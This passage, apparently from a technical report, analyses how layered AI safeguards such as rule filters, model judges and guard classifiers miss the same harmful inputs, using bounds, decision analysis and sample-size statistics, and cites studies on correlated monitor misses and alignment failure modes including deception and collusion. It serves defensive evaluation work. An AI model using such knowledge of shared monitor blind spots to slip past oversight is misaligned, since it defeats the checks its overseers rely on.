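A single finding can also increase the variance. If one of the three factors turns out to be 2, the variance of the product rises from 1.37 to 3.11. Saltelli averages the variance over all the values the factor might have, so the expected variance cannot rise. Bounds don't need this averaging, because a pinch can never widen them.

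Variance shares have a more serious problem when used to choose a set of tests. When the inputs are independent, the index for two inputs together is at least the sum of their separate indices, so the method can detect complements but never substitutes, such as I–O and R–O when all the layers are independent. The joint miss rates on a route also limit one another, so they are not independent inputs.

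### Indices for vague probabilities

Variance decomposition needs a probability distribution for every input. Oakley and O'Hagan argue that the most useful measures start from a joint distribution over the inputs. But Hart and Gremaud (2018) point out in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* that analysts often struggle to specify one because they know too little about the inputs.

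Jim Hall offers a compromise in a paper in Hanson and Hemez's volume. The analyst states a set of distributions instead of one, calculates Saltelli's first-order index for many members of the set, and reports the lowest and highest values. Hall tries this on a vibrating mass attached to a spring. The analyst knows the general shape of the distributions for the spring's stiffness and the driving frequency but has only ranges for their parameters. The share of the output's variance due to each input is:

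| Input | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0% | 7% |
| Stiffness | 18% | 76% |
| Frequency | 19% | 70% |

The analyst can safely leave the mass until last but can't say whether to study stiffness or frequency first. The highest shares can't all occur together, since they add up to more than 100%. The calculation also takes a lot of computing. Hall tested about 30,000 combinations of parameters and drew 50,000 samples for each.

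A fourth input, the damping coefficient, has no row. Hall knows only that it lies between 5 and 10 and assumes no distribution for it, so it has no variance to apportion. An unmeasured dependence between safeguards likewise has bounds but no known distribution. If we allow every possible distribution for the risks of routes A and B, L–J's share of the variance could be anything from 0% (if L–J's joint miss rate were certain) to 100% (if route A's risk were certain). Hall's indices become useful only when the developer can rule out some of those distributions.

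Hall's *Uncertainty-based sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions* (2006) extends the same idea to entropy and to the financial value of learning an input. The financial version is the most relevant to a developer with a decision to make.

### A limit of 0.03

Suppose the developer can tolerate a system risk of 0.03. The system is acceptable if the whole interval is at or below 0.03, and unacceptable if the whole interval is above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the developer doesn't know enough to say whether the system is acceptable. Aughenbaugh and Paredis use essentially this test to check whether a choice is sensitive to missing information.

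| Pairs measured | Risk interval | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.15 | None |
| L–J | q to q + 0.05 | Unacceptable if q is above 0.03 |
| I–O | 0 to s + 0.10 | None |
| L–J and I–O | q to q + s | Acceptable if q + s is at most 0.03; unacceptable if q is above 0.03 |

Here q is the joint miss rate of L and J, and s is that of I and O.

Measuring L–J alone can show that the system is unacceptable but not that it is acceptable, because route A could still succeed on 5% of attempts even if L and J never missed together. Measuring I–O alone can't show either, because route B could still have any risk from 0 to 0.10. Finding I and O independent narrowed the range of possible risks by 30.7%, but only by ruling out risks above 0.104, which are far above the limit.

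Measuring both pairs can show that the system is acceptable. If both are independent, the risk is at most 0.013 + 0.004 = 0.017. With L–J at 0.013, the system would still be acceptable if I–O were as high as 0.017, a phi of about 0.22.

Assuming independence everywhere and varying one dependence at a time can miss combinations that change which option is better. Aughenbaugh and Paredis give an example in which the first option's value minus the second's is 2x − 3y − 3. x is between 3 and 5, with a best guess of 4, and y is between 2 and 7, with a best guess of 5. Varying one quantity while holding the other at its best guess gives differences between −16 and −1, so the second option always seems better. Varying both gives a range of −18 to 1, so the first option could be better.

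The same thing happens on route A. If everything else is independent, complete overlap between any two of its layers raises the system risk to at most 0.018, so no single dependence on that route seems able to push the risk over the limit. But if all three layers overlap completely, the risk is 0.062, even with L and J independent.

Bounds prevent this error, but if the analyst computes them gate by gate, they can come out too wide, and the developer may pay for a test to resolve a doubt that doesn't exist. Aughenbaugh and Paredis suggest that such false alarms may be preferable when failure is very costly, though not when the cost of waiting is higher.

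### How likely a verdict is

The developer can draw up the table of verdicts without assuming which findings are likely. But the developer needs a prior, a probability distribution for the joint miss rate before anyone measures it, to say how often L–J would settle the matter.

If q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, it exceeds 0.03 with probability 0.7. Other priors give quite different answers:

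| Prior for L–J | Probability of an "unacceptable" verdict |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.013 to 0.10, with no negative dependence | 0.80 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Half the probability on exact independence, half uniform from 0 to 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.26 |

A developer could defend any of these. A uniform prior is neutral on only one scale. It makes a value between 0.01 and 0.10 nine times as likely as one below 0.01, while the logarithmic prior makes the two ranges equally likely.

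If the developer gives L–J and I–O independent uniform priors over their possible ranges, there is a 0.09 probability that measuring both will show the system is acceptable, a 0.70 probability that it will show the system is unacceptable, and a 0.21 probability that the developer still won't be able to tell.

### The value of changing a decision

A likely verdict isn't necessarily valuable. For example, learning that a system is unacceptable doesn't affect the developer's decision if they would have held it back anyway.

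Decision analysts deal with this by calculating the expected value of perfect information. In another paper in Hanson and Hemez's volume, Jeremy Oakley defines the partial version, for learning a single input, as

E[max E(U | Xᵢ)] − max E(U),

where U is the benefit of a decision and each maximum is over the available decisions. The second term is the expected benefit of the best decision now. The first is the expected benefit if the decision-maker can learn Xᵢ before choosing. An input that would never change the decision is worth nothing, however much variance it causes. Oakley therefore warns that variance can put inputs in the wrong order, and considers partial EVPI the one correct measure when a model exists to guide a clearly defined decision.

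Oakley's example compares three treatment plans for acid reflux using a model with 23 uncertain inputs. Learning how often symptoms return in the first six months on one class of drug is worth the most, at about $21 per patient. Learning any other input is worth less than $5 per patient. A health service can multiply these values by the number of patients and compare the result with the cost of a study.

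Suppose a successful attack on the five-layer system costs $10,000, and launching the system brings $300 in benefits for each attack it will face. Launching then breaks even at a risk of 0.03. As before, let q be route B's risk and t be route A's, and assume that no attempt succeeds on both routes and that q and t are unrelated.

The values below use two priors. The uniform prior spreads q evenly from 0 to 0.10 and t evenly from 0 to 0.05. The other gives each route an 80% chance of having exactly the risk that independence implies, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the same range as the uniform prior.

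| Learned exactly | Uniform prior | Mostly independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Route B's risk, q | $1.25 | $57 |
| Route A's risk, t | $0 | $33 |
| Both | $9 | $75 |

Under the uniform prior, the expected risk is 0.075, so the developer holds back the system unless a test shows that the risk is low enough. Learning q changes the decision only if q is below 0.005, which is unlikely. The 70% chance of showing that the system is unacceptable has no value to this developer, because it would hold the system back anyway. Learning both risks is worth about seven times as much as learning q alone, because the developer can identify most of the cases where launching is worthwhile only by learning that the risk is low on both routes.

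Under the mostly independent prior, the expected risk is about 0.026, so the developer would launch without testing. A bad result on either route can now prevent a serious mistake. Each test is therefore valuable alone, and the two together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. The change in the prior has turned the tests from complements into substitutes.

There is also disagreement about whether to judge a system by its expected risk or by the upper bound on its risk. If a test shows that L and J never miss together, the expected system risk under the uniform prior is 0.025, and a decision analyst would recommend launching. But the risk could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, so a developer who has promised to stay below 0.03 can't yet say that the system complies. Expected risk is a reasonable standard for someone who bears the losses and can average them over many decisions,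 but it is a weaker basis for assuring a regulator, who may not share the prior.

### When width is good enough

Suppose nobody has set the limit on tolerable risk yet, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. A measurement leaves open whether the system meets the limit only if the limit falls inside the remaining interval, and the probability of that is the interval's width divided by 0.15. The percentage reduction in width is therefore the probability that the measurement settles the question. Measuring L–J settles it for two thirds of the possible limits, whatever the finding.

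The logarithmic measure has the same justification if the limit is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude above the floor. That assumption may be more accurate for safeguards, because few developers would set a limit of 0.12. With a floor of 0.001, L–J at independence settles 68.5% of the possible limits, and I–O settles only 7.3%.

Width is therefore a reasonable substitute when the limit is unknown, or when several customers or regulators will apply different limits. It is misleading when the limit is known and lies near one end of the interval, as 0.03 does here. The reductions in width for I–O then look useful even though the test alone can't settle anything. Width also doesn't account for what the developer would do without the test.

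Using the value of information solves both problems, but it requires a prior. A developer who refuses to assume that L and J are independent, for lack of evidence, may have no better evidence for a uniform distribution over their joint miss rate. Independence is itself a prior that puts all the probability on a single value of that rate. A spread-out prior is less extreme, but the dollar values above for L–J differ by a factor of 45 depending on the prior, and the miss rates give no reason to prefer one prior over the other.

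A decision analyst could reply that the developer has to choose a test anyway, that any choice implies some view of what the test is likely to find, and that it is better to state that view so others can challenge it. This is a good reason to calculate the value under several priors, but not to trust any single result. Here, testing L–J is worth more than testing route A's risk under both priors, so a developer who can run only one of those tests can choose without settling which prior is right.

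The table of verdicts should come first, since it needs only a limit and the bounds. It shows that a developer who wants to prove the five-layer system acceptable will need at least two tests. Width can then help choose between sets of tests that could lead to the same verdicts. The developer needs a prior only to weigh the chance of a verdict against the cost of reaching it.

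## What has been measured about AI safeguards

A developer choosing a prior for L–J or I–O needs to know how strongly similar safeguards have depended on each other. Two research teams published such measurements in 2026, one for layers that check the actions of AI agents, like the layers on route B, and the other for seven safeguards around a chat model.

### Rule filters and model judges

Yang ran five layers on the same 1,119 labelled actions. One layer was the rule filter, and the other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). Yang measured misses on the 560 actions that a layer should block.

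| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The filter let through 75 actions, and the judge missed 7 of them (9%), close to its overall miss rate. The two judges each missed 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same, so each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed.

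These counts use a lenient definition, under which an action is considered caught if a layer sends it to a human for review. Yang also used a strict definition, which counts such an action as missed. Under the strict definition, the median phi is 0.014 for the four pairs of a filter and a judge (range −0.03 to 0.05) and 0.43 for the six pairs of judges (range 0.33 to 0.60). Under the lenient definition, the medians are 0.002 and 0.34.

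The definition matters most for the GPT-5.5 judge, which flagged cases for human review most often. Its miss rate is 1.4% under the lenient definition and 9.8% under the strict one. Its phi with the other judges is between 0.15 and 0.25 under the lenient definition and at least 0.33 under the strict one.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Its phi was between 0.40 and 0.50 with the other four judges under the strict definition, and 0.06 with the rule filter.

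The low figures for the filter do not prove independence. Yang also tested whether a miss by the filter changed the odds of a miss by the judge by no more than a factor of two, and could not establish this for any of the four pairs. For the filter and the GPT-5.5 judge, the data were compatible with a filter miss changing the odds of a judge miss to anything from a third to ten times what they would otherwise be.

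The result also weakened when Yang ran the filter and three judges on another team's data, about 560 risky pieces of code. Every layer missed most of them, and the pairs that included the filter were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's low values may therefore apply only to attacks that the layers usually catch.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises each stack by a count of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each missed at the stack's typical rate:

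n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product.

For the two judges above, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent layer with the same miss rate would. For the filter and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is about 2.1. Because this is above 2, the two layers missed the same action slightly less often than independent layers would.

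Under the strict definition, pairs of judges count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule filter with one judge counts as 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together count as 1.65, so a developer could raise this measure by replacing three of them with the rule filter.

Two safeguards that overlap completely have a count of exactly 1 only if their miss rates are equal. On the collection where the filter missed 52.9% of actions, complete overlap between the filter and a judge would give a count between 1.54 and 1.73. One of these pairs scored 1.75, which could be mistaken for near independence but is close to the 1.64 that complete overlap would give for that pair. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible count next to each result.

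The count also doesn't measure what share of attacks gets through. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks count as two full layers, yet 81% of attacks get past both. For a risk interval, the developer needs the joint miss rate, which is g raised to the power n.

### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer added

Developers often compare safeguards by their individual miss rates. Yang checked whether those rates predict how much a layer adds to a stack. Leaving out one of the four judges at a time gives four three-judge stacks. For each stack, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed and an added layer then caught. The totals below sum the four counts, so one action can appear more than once.

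| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule filter with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule filter and the fourth judge have almost the same miss rate, but the filter catches nearly four times as many of the remaining actions. Under the lenient definition, the gap narrows to 31 against 21.

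The extra cloud rules reduced the filter's miss rate by a fifth but did not change the stack's joint misses. Nearly all of the improvement came from one collection, where all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A developer who judged the new rules by the filter's miss rate alone would have thought they made the system safer.

Accuracy still matters. The blocklist works the same way as the rule filter but misses so much that it adds only 9 catches. To be useful, an extra layer must be good at catching inputs the others miss, and its overall miss rate predicts this poorly.

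### Seven safeguards around one model

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safeguards on an open-weight chat model, including text filters, detectors that read the model's internal activations, and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text. The team ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, using the same 100 harmful requests. Across the fifteen pairs of safeguards the team could measure, the phi correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.75.

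They then compared requests of similar difficulty, measuring difficulty by how many of the other safeguards had failed on each request. Two of the fifteen pairs still showed a statistically significant positive association, and only one did after a correction for the number of pairs tested. Which pairs were significant depended on how the team labelled attacks as successes or failures.

Yang cites the range of 0.30 to 0.75, but the revised version of the study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, no longer reports it. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the attacks in the earlier version shared a stream of random numbers. If two safeguards did nothing, the attack on one would repeat the attack on the other, so the results would match for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. The revised study gives every attack its own random numbers and runs the whole experiment three times.

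In the revised results, phi is between 0.49 and 0.65 for the fifteen pairs without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model three times with no safeguard, and the average phi between those runs was 0.62. The highest phi for any pair of safeguards is 0.026 above that, well within the variation between runs.

This is less surprising given how little most of the safeguards did. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 72% to 75% of the time with five of the seven. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave a harmful answer, so the model's own refusals were credited to whichever safeguard was in place. The correlations between those five safeguards therefore mostly reflect the same model refusing the same requests.

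The guard model cut the success rate to 3%. Its phi with the other safeguards is between 0.01 and 0.11. When one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another fails 72% of the time, phi cannot be higher than about 0.11. The guard model and one of the text filters reach that maximum, so every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter, even though a phi of 0.11 looks close to independence.

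Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of the prompts, so their phi with each other was 1. This value is correct as a measure of risk, because adding one safeguard to the other would give no protection on those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the two work in similar ways.

Finally, they attacked the safeguards together. Without the guard model, the other six combined let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six individual rates gives an estimate of 14%, and counting the requests on which all six had failed separately gives 47%. In the earlier version of the study, the estimate from the separate results was 19%, but the attack on the combined safeguards never succeeded. The estimates from separate attacks were too low in the later version and too high in the earlier one.

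Some safeguards also change the input that other safeguards receive. One adds instructions to the model, and another replaces the prompt with several altered copies. Together, the safeguards refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that none had refused by itself. Safeguards like these need testing in the order the product runs them, because a miss by one can depend on how an earlier one changed the input.

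### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Two layers can miss the same inputs because those inputs are hard for any safeguard to recognise. They can also miss the same inputs because they work in the same way, for example because both judges learned from similar data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model of shared difficulty that goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on independently written software. For two safeguards, it gives

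joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁(x), m₂(x)).

Here m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the probabilities that the first and second layers miss input x, and p₁ and p₂ are their averages over all inputs. The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder for one layer tend to be harder for the other. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently once the input is fixed.

In the earlier example where a fifth of attempts are hard, 0.04 of all attempts get past both safeguards, R and I, compared with 0.008 if their misses were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.032, and phi is 0.39. This phi is nearly as high as the median for Yang's judges, even though R and I have nothing in common except that some attempts are hard for both.

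A shared mechanism would also make both probabilities high on the same inputs, so the covariance alone cannot show which cause is at work. Researchers need a separate measure of difficulty, and their results depend on which one they choose. Yang scored each action by how many other layers missed it:

| Layers used to score difficulty | Share explained, lenient definition | Share explained, strict definition |
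|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule filter | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The figures are the share of the judges' excess joint misses that difficulty explains. Neither set of scoring layers is clearly better. Including the rule filter may understate the role of difficulty, because the filter's misses are a poor guide to what is hard for a judge. Using only judges may overstate it, because a weakness that all the judges share would look like difficulty.

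Yang also tested one possible cause of joint misses, a shared difficulty in spotting disguised commands, by flagging the actions that contained them. If the judges shared this difficulty, they should have missed more of these actions together. They missed fewer, but at most three joint misses involved the most clearly disguised commands, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a cleaner measure of difficulty because they knew how often each request succeeded with no safeguard in place. When they adjusted for difficulty, the average phi of the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On a second model, which refused far more requests, it fell by only 34%. Difficulty seems to explain much of the correlation between safeguards, but the share it explains varies too much between studies to carry over to another system.

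The risk interval depends only on how often the layers miss together, not on why, but the cause matters when a developer wants to reduce the risk. A judge with different training could help if two judges share a weakness from their training. If some attacks are hard to recognise from the text, another judge will probably miss them too, and the developer may need a different kind of protection, such as limits on what the agent can do.

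The cause also affects whether a measured phi applies elsewhere. In the example with R and I, phi is 0.39 when a fifth of attempts are hard but 0 when all are, because the two layers miss hard attempts independently. A test set with an unrealistic mix of easy and hard attempts can therefore give the wrong phi even if it measures each kind correctly.

### Pairs that nobody has measured

Few joint measurements of safeguards are available. Alotaibi and colleagues searched five research databases up to February 2026 and found no study that reported the correlation between two defences facing the same adaptive attacker. Yang looked for earlier measurements of a stack and found only the study by Alotaibi and colleagues. Both searches covered the research literature, so developers may still report joint miss rates in safety cases or in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and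 safeguards. A developer who runs two layers on the same test set could report in one line how many harmful inputs got past both.

For most pairs of safeguards, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on other tasks.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items. The average correlation (phi) between their errors was 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula for the effective number of votes from k judges with average correlation phi, k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi), gives about 2.2 here. The phi values can be compared with Yang's and cover much the same range, but the effective number of votes can't be compared with Yang's count of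 layers because it describes how much averaging the votes helps.

Other studies use measures that are harder to apply to safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. But this measure cannot show how often two safeguards will both miss an attack, because whenever both miss, they have given the same wrong answer.

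*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error depends partly on how the event turned out, which is the same for all three models, so these correlations would probably overestimate phi between safeguards.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why the rule for combining answers matters. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A safeguard stack works more like the last case, because one layer is enough to stop an attack. Models with correlated errors can therefore still add protection in a stack, but any one of them can also block a harmless request.

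Knowing how two layers were built can also help. Ghanem lists six things that AI systems may have in common:

- training data
- the base model or its predecessors
- the training procedure and vendor
- the surrounding tools and prompts
- the method of checking
- what they check against, such as a written specification

Using a different vendor changes the third item on Ghanem's list and perhaps part of the second, but two vendors may still train on much of the same public data. A rule filter and a model judge check in different ways, which fits Yang's low values for those pairs. Ghanem argues that the listed items are likely to matter, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes to phi.

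Leonard Dung and Florian Mai took a similar approach to training methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The failure modes include a sudden jump in a system's capabilities, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems.

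Three of the techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI, or on labels from a weaker supervisor. In Dung and Mai's table, all three have the same five failure modes, and the second and third also share a sixth, collusion. Two other techniques share only one failure mode in the table, which is that the model may generalise dangerously from its safety training. One of these techniques has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations.

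The comparison is theoretical, and parts of it are uncertain. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The comparison also gives no probabilities, and two techniques that share five rare failure modes could fail together less often than two that share a single frequent one. A list like this can suggest which pairs deserve a high target for phi, but not what the target should be.

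### Measured values in the five-layer example

The five-layer example can now use Yang's two medians as pinching targets instead of independence. The table uses a phi of 0.014 for every pair that includes L, the rule filter, and 0.43 for every other pair, since R, I, O and J are all based on language models. The range shows the results if phi for those other pairs is anywhere from 0.33 to 0.60, as it was for Yang's judges.

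| Pair | Joint miss rate | Reduction | Range | Reduction at independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L–J | 0.014 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| O–J | 0.033 | 22.1% | 18–30% | 3.3% |
| I–O | 0.029 | 13.7% | 7–18% | 30.7% |
| R–O | 0.033 | 11.3% | 4–16% | 30.0% |
| I–J | 0.043 | 8.7% | 3–18% | 0% |
| R–I | 0.043 | 4.7% | 0–10% | 28.0% |
| R–J | 0.049 | 0% | 0–10% | 0% |
| O–L, I–L, R–L | 0.008–0.014 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

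Only the value for L–J comes from the same kinds of layer doing the same job. The others are analogies, some of them loose:

- **I–O:** Yang's judges are general-purpose chat models that all read the same action. I and O are classifiers, and one reads the user's text while the other reads the model's answer. They may overlap less than the judges did.
- **R–I and R–O:** R is the model's own refusal. The closest measurements are those of Alotaibi and Ahmed, but their success rates already include the model's refusals, so they do not give a separate phi between refusal and a classifier.
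- **O–J, I–J and R–J:** No study here pairs a safeguard for chat with a judge of agents' actions.
- **O–L, I–L and R–L:** Yang measured the filter only against judges of the same actions. These pairs would need a phi of at least 0.32 before measuring them narrowed the interval.

L–J still ranks first, but O–J rises from fifth to second because correlation between the routes lowers the highest possible risk. But O–J still adds nothing once L–J has been measured, so I–O remains the best second test. It would remove 41% of the remaining width, compared with 92% if I and O were independent.

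After both tests, the system risk would be between 0.014 and 0.044, so a developer with a limit of 0.03 still couldn't tell whether the system was acceptable. The two tests could show that it was only if phi for I–O were 0.20 or less, and every pair of Yang's judges was above that under the strict definition. If the classifiers behave like those judges, the developer would probably need to measure how often R, I and O all miss together, and could save a round of testing by running all three on the same inputs from the start.

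The developer also needs to check the value for L–J on its own attacks. If L and J were midway between complete overlap and independence on Yang's scale, as the filter and judges roughly were on the other team's code, their joint miss rate would be about 0.039. The system risk would then be between 0.039 and 0.089, and the first test alone would show that the system was unacceptable.

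## The cost and precision of measuring a dependence

A real test counts joint misses in a sample of inputs, so it can only narrow the joint miss rate to an interval.

### What 560 inputs can show

Yang's rule filter and one of the judges missed the same 7 of 560 harmful actions, or 1.25%. The exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a test of this size would produce 7 or more joint misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, 7 or fewer would be equally rare.

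If L and J in the five-layer example gave this result, route B's risk would be between 0.005 and 0.0256. Route A could still add 0 to 0.05, so the system risk would be between 0.005 and 0.076. The measurement would narrow the range of possible system risk by 53.0%, compared with 66.7% if the developer learned the joint miss rate exactly.

The table shows what other sample sizes would achieve if L and J missed inputs independently and the count was close to its expected value.

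| Harmful inputs | Joint misses | 95% interval for L–J | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003–0.054 | 30.5% |
| 560 | 7 | 0.0050–0.0256 | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.0069–0.0221 | 56.5% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 0.0109–0.0154 | 63.6% |
| No limit | – | 0.013 | 66.7% |

The first 100 inputs provide almost half of the possible reduction, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs adds only 7 percentage points. Once there are more than a few joint misses, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many inputs.

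More overlap in misses widens the interval. Yang's pair of judges both missed 29 of 560 cases, which gives an interval of 3.5% to 7.4% for the joint miss rate. The same count for L and J would reduce the system's uncertainty by only 41%.

A developer with a risk limit can use it to choose a sample size. With L–J and I–O both exactly independent, the system risk was at most 0.017, below the limit of 0.03. But if a test on 560 inputs found 7 joint misses for L–J and 2 for I–O, the upper ends of the two intervals would be 0.0256 and 0.0128. Their sum, 0.038, is above the limit, so the developer couldn't show that the system was acceptable. With 1,500 inputs and joint misses at about the same rates (20 and 6), the sum would fall to 0.029, just under the limit.

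Harm requires either L and J to miss together or I and O to miss together, so those two joint miss rates are enough to calculate this upper bound, without the individual miss rates.

### When no joint misses turn up

A test of two good layers may find no joint misses. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

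The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of no joint misses in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use to plan small medical trials:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which is where the 3 comes from. Solving for n instead gives the number of inputs that must produce no joint misses:

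| Joint miss rate to rule out | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These are limits on one side only. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will put the upper end at about 3.7/n.

A developer should usually plan for more inputs than the table shows, because a single joint miss leaves the test too small to rule out the target rate. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, a test of 2,995 inputs has only a 22% chance of finding no joint misses. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. After one joint miss, the developer would need about 4,740 inputs in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

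Estimating a rare joint-miss rate takes far more data than ruling out a higher rate. With 16 joint misses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the observed rate. Observing 16 takes around 16,000 inputs if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and around 160,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to monitoring the safety of medicines, applies the rule to subgroups such as age groups. A developer could do the same for attacks in one language. But if a test has only 50 such attacks and the layers jointly miss none of them, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 5.8%, even if the true rate is zero. The guide warns that the rule can make unobserved events look more frequent than they are. A high limit from a small subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more inputs and shouldn't be treated as evidence of a weakness.

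### What confidence limits do to the guarantee

The Fréchet bounds are certain to contain the true risk if the miss rates are right, but a 95% confidence interval can miss the true value in up to 5% of tests. A risk interval that combines the two is therefore not certain to contain the true risk, so the range of 0.005 to 0.076 above should be labelled as holding with 95% confidence.

Errors can add up when a calculation uses several confidence intervals. The chance that at least one of ten 95% intervals is wrong could be as high as 50%, by the Fréchet bound for "any". Using 99.5% intervals lowers this maximum to 5%, whatever the dependence between the estimates, but makes the intervals wider. With 7 joint misses in 560, the reduction from L–J would fall from 53% to about 47%.

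The 1,500-input test needs no such correction because its upper bound uses only the upper ends of two intervals. Each upper end falls below the true value in at most 2.5% of tests, so the bound has at least 95% confidence.

In a real system, the baseline is also uncertain, because the individual miss rates have sampling error. Yang's judge missed 59 of 560 actions, so the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 8.1% to 13.4%.

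Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper limits everywhere as a precaution can lead to a worse choice when the limits feed into a later decision. Suppose a developer is choosing a judge to work with L. With the first candidate, 0 of 100 harmful inputs got past both layers, and with the second, 150 of 10,000 did. The upper limits are 3.0% and 1.7%, which favours the second candidate largely because it has had more testing. Under a uniform prior, the expected rates are about 1.0% and 1.5%, which favours the first.

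Winkler and his co-authors recommend stating all the available information as a prior and using the full posterior distribution. That suits a choice between two judges, but a developer who has promised a regulator that the risk is below 0.03 still needs the limit.

### Collecting the data

The logs of a deployed stack usually can't supply these counts. If layer I blocks an input, the layers after it never receive it, so the logs don't show whether those layers would have missed it.

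Calculating phi requires running both layers on the same inputs, including inputs that one of them would have blocked. Measuring only the joint miss rate takes less work. An input that the first layer stops can't be a joint miss, so the second layer only has to check what the first one missed.

Testing the second layer only on inputs the first layer missed saves a lot of work when the second layer is a person. Suppose a developer runs I on 1,000 harmful inputs and it misses 80. Human reviewers check only those 80 and miss 12. The joint miss rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, and the reviewers' conditional miss rate is 12 in 80, or 15%.

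The developer knows the joint result for all 1,000 inputs, so the 95% interval is 0.6% to 2.1%, the same as for a 1,000-input test. If the reviewers had instead checked 80 inputs chosen at random from the full set, they and I would probably both have missed about one of the same inputs, giving an interval of 0.03% to 6.8%. The developer should also mix in harmless inputs, or the reviewers will soon notice that everything they see is harmful.

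The 80 reviews alone don't give phi, but also reviewing a sample of the blocked inputs gives an estimate. If the reviewers check 100 of the 920 inputs that I stopped and miss 5, their expected number of misses across all 920 is about 46. Their overall miss rate is then about 5.8%, and phi is 0.12. This takes 180 reviews instead of 1,000, but the estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in the sample of 100 alone would allow a phi from 0.03 to 0.22. The risk interval needs only the joint miss rate, so the extra reviews are useful mainly for comparison with published values of phi.

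If neither layer changes the other's input, the developer can test them in any order, running the cheaper layer first and the more expensive one only on the inputs that remain. This also works for measuring how often R, I and O all miss together. I needs to run only on R's misses, and O only on the inputs that both R and I miss. But the developer then learns nothing about the R–O or I–O dependence separately.

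Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the inputs through the model with no added safeguard. On one of their models, a detector that reads internal activations blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. The phi coefficient between attacks succeeding with the detector and without it was 0.965, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Without the run that has no safeguard, the developer would wrongly conclude that the detector stops 64% of harm.

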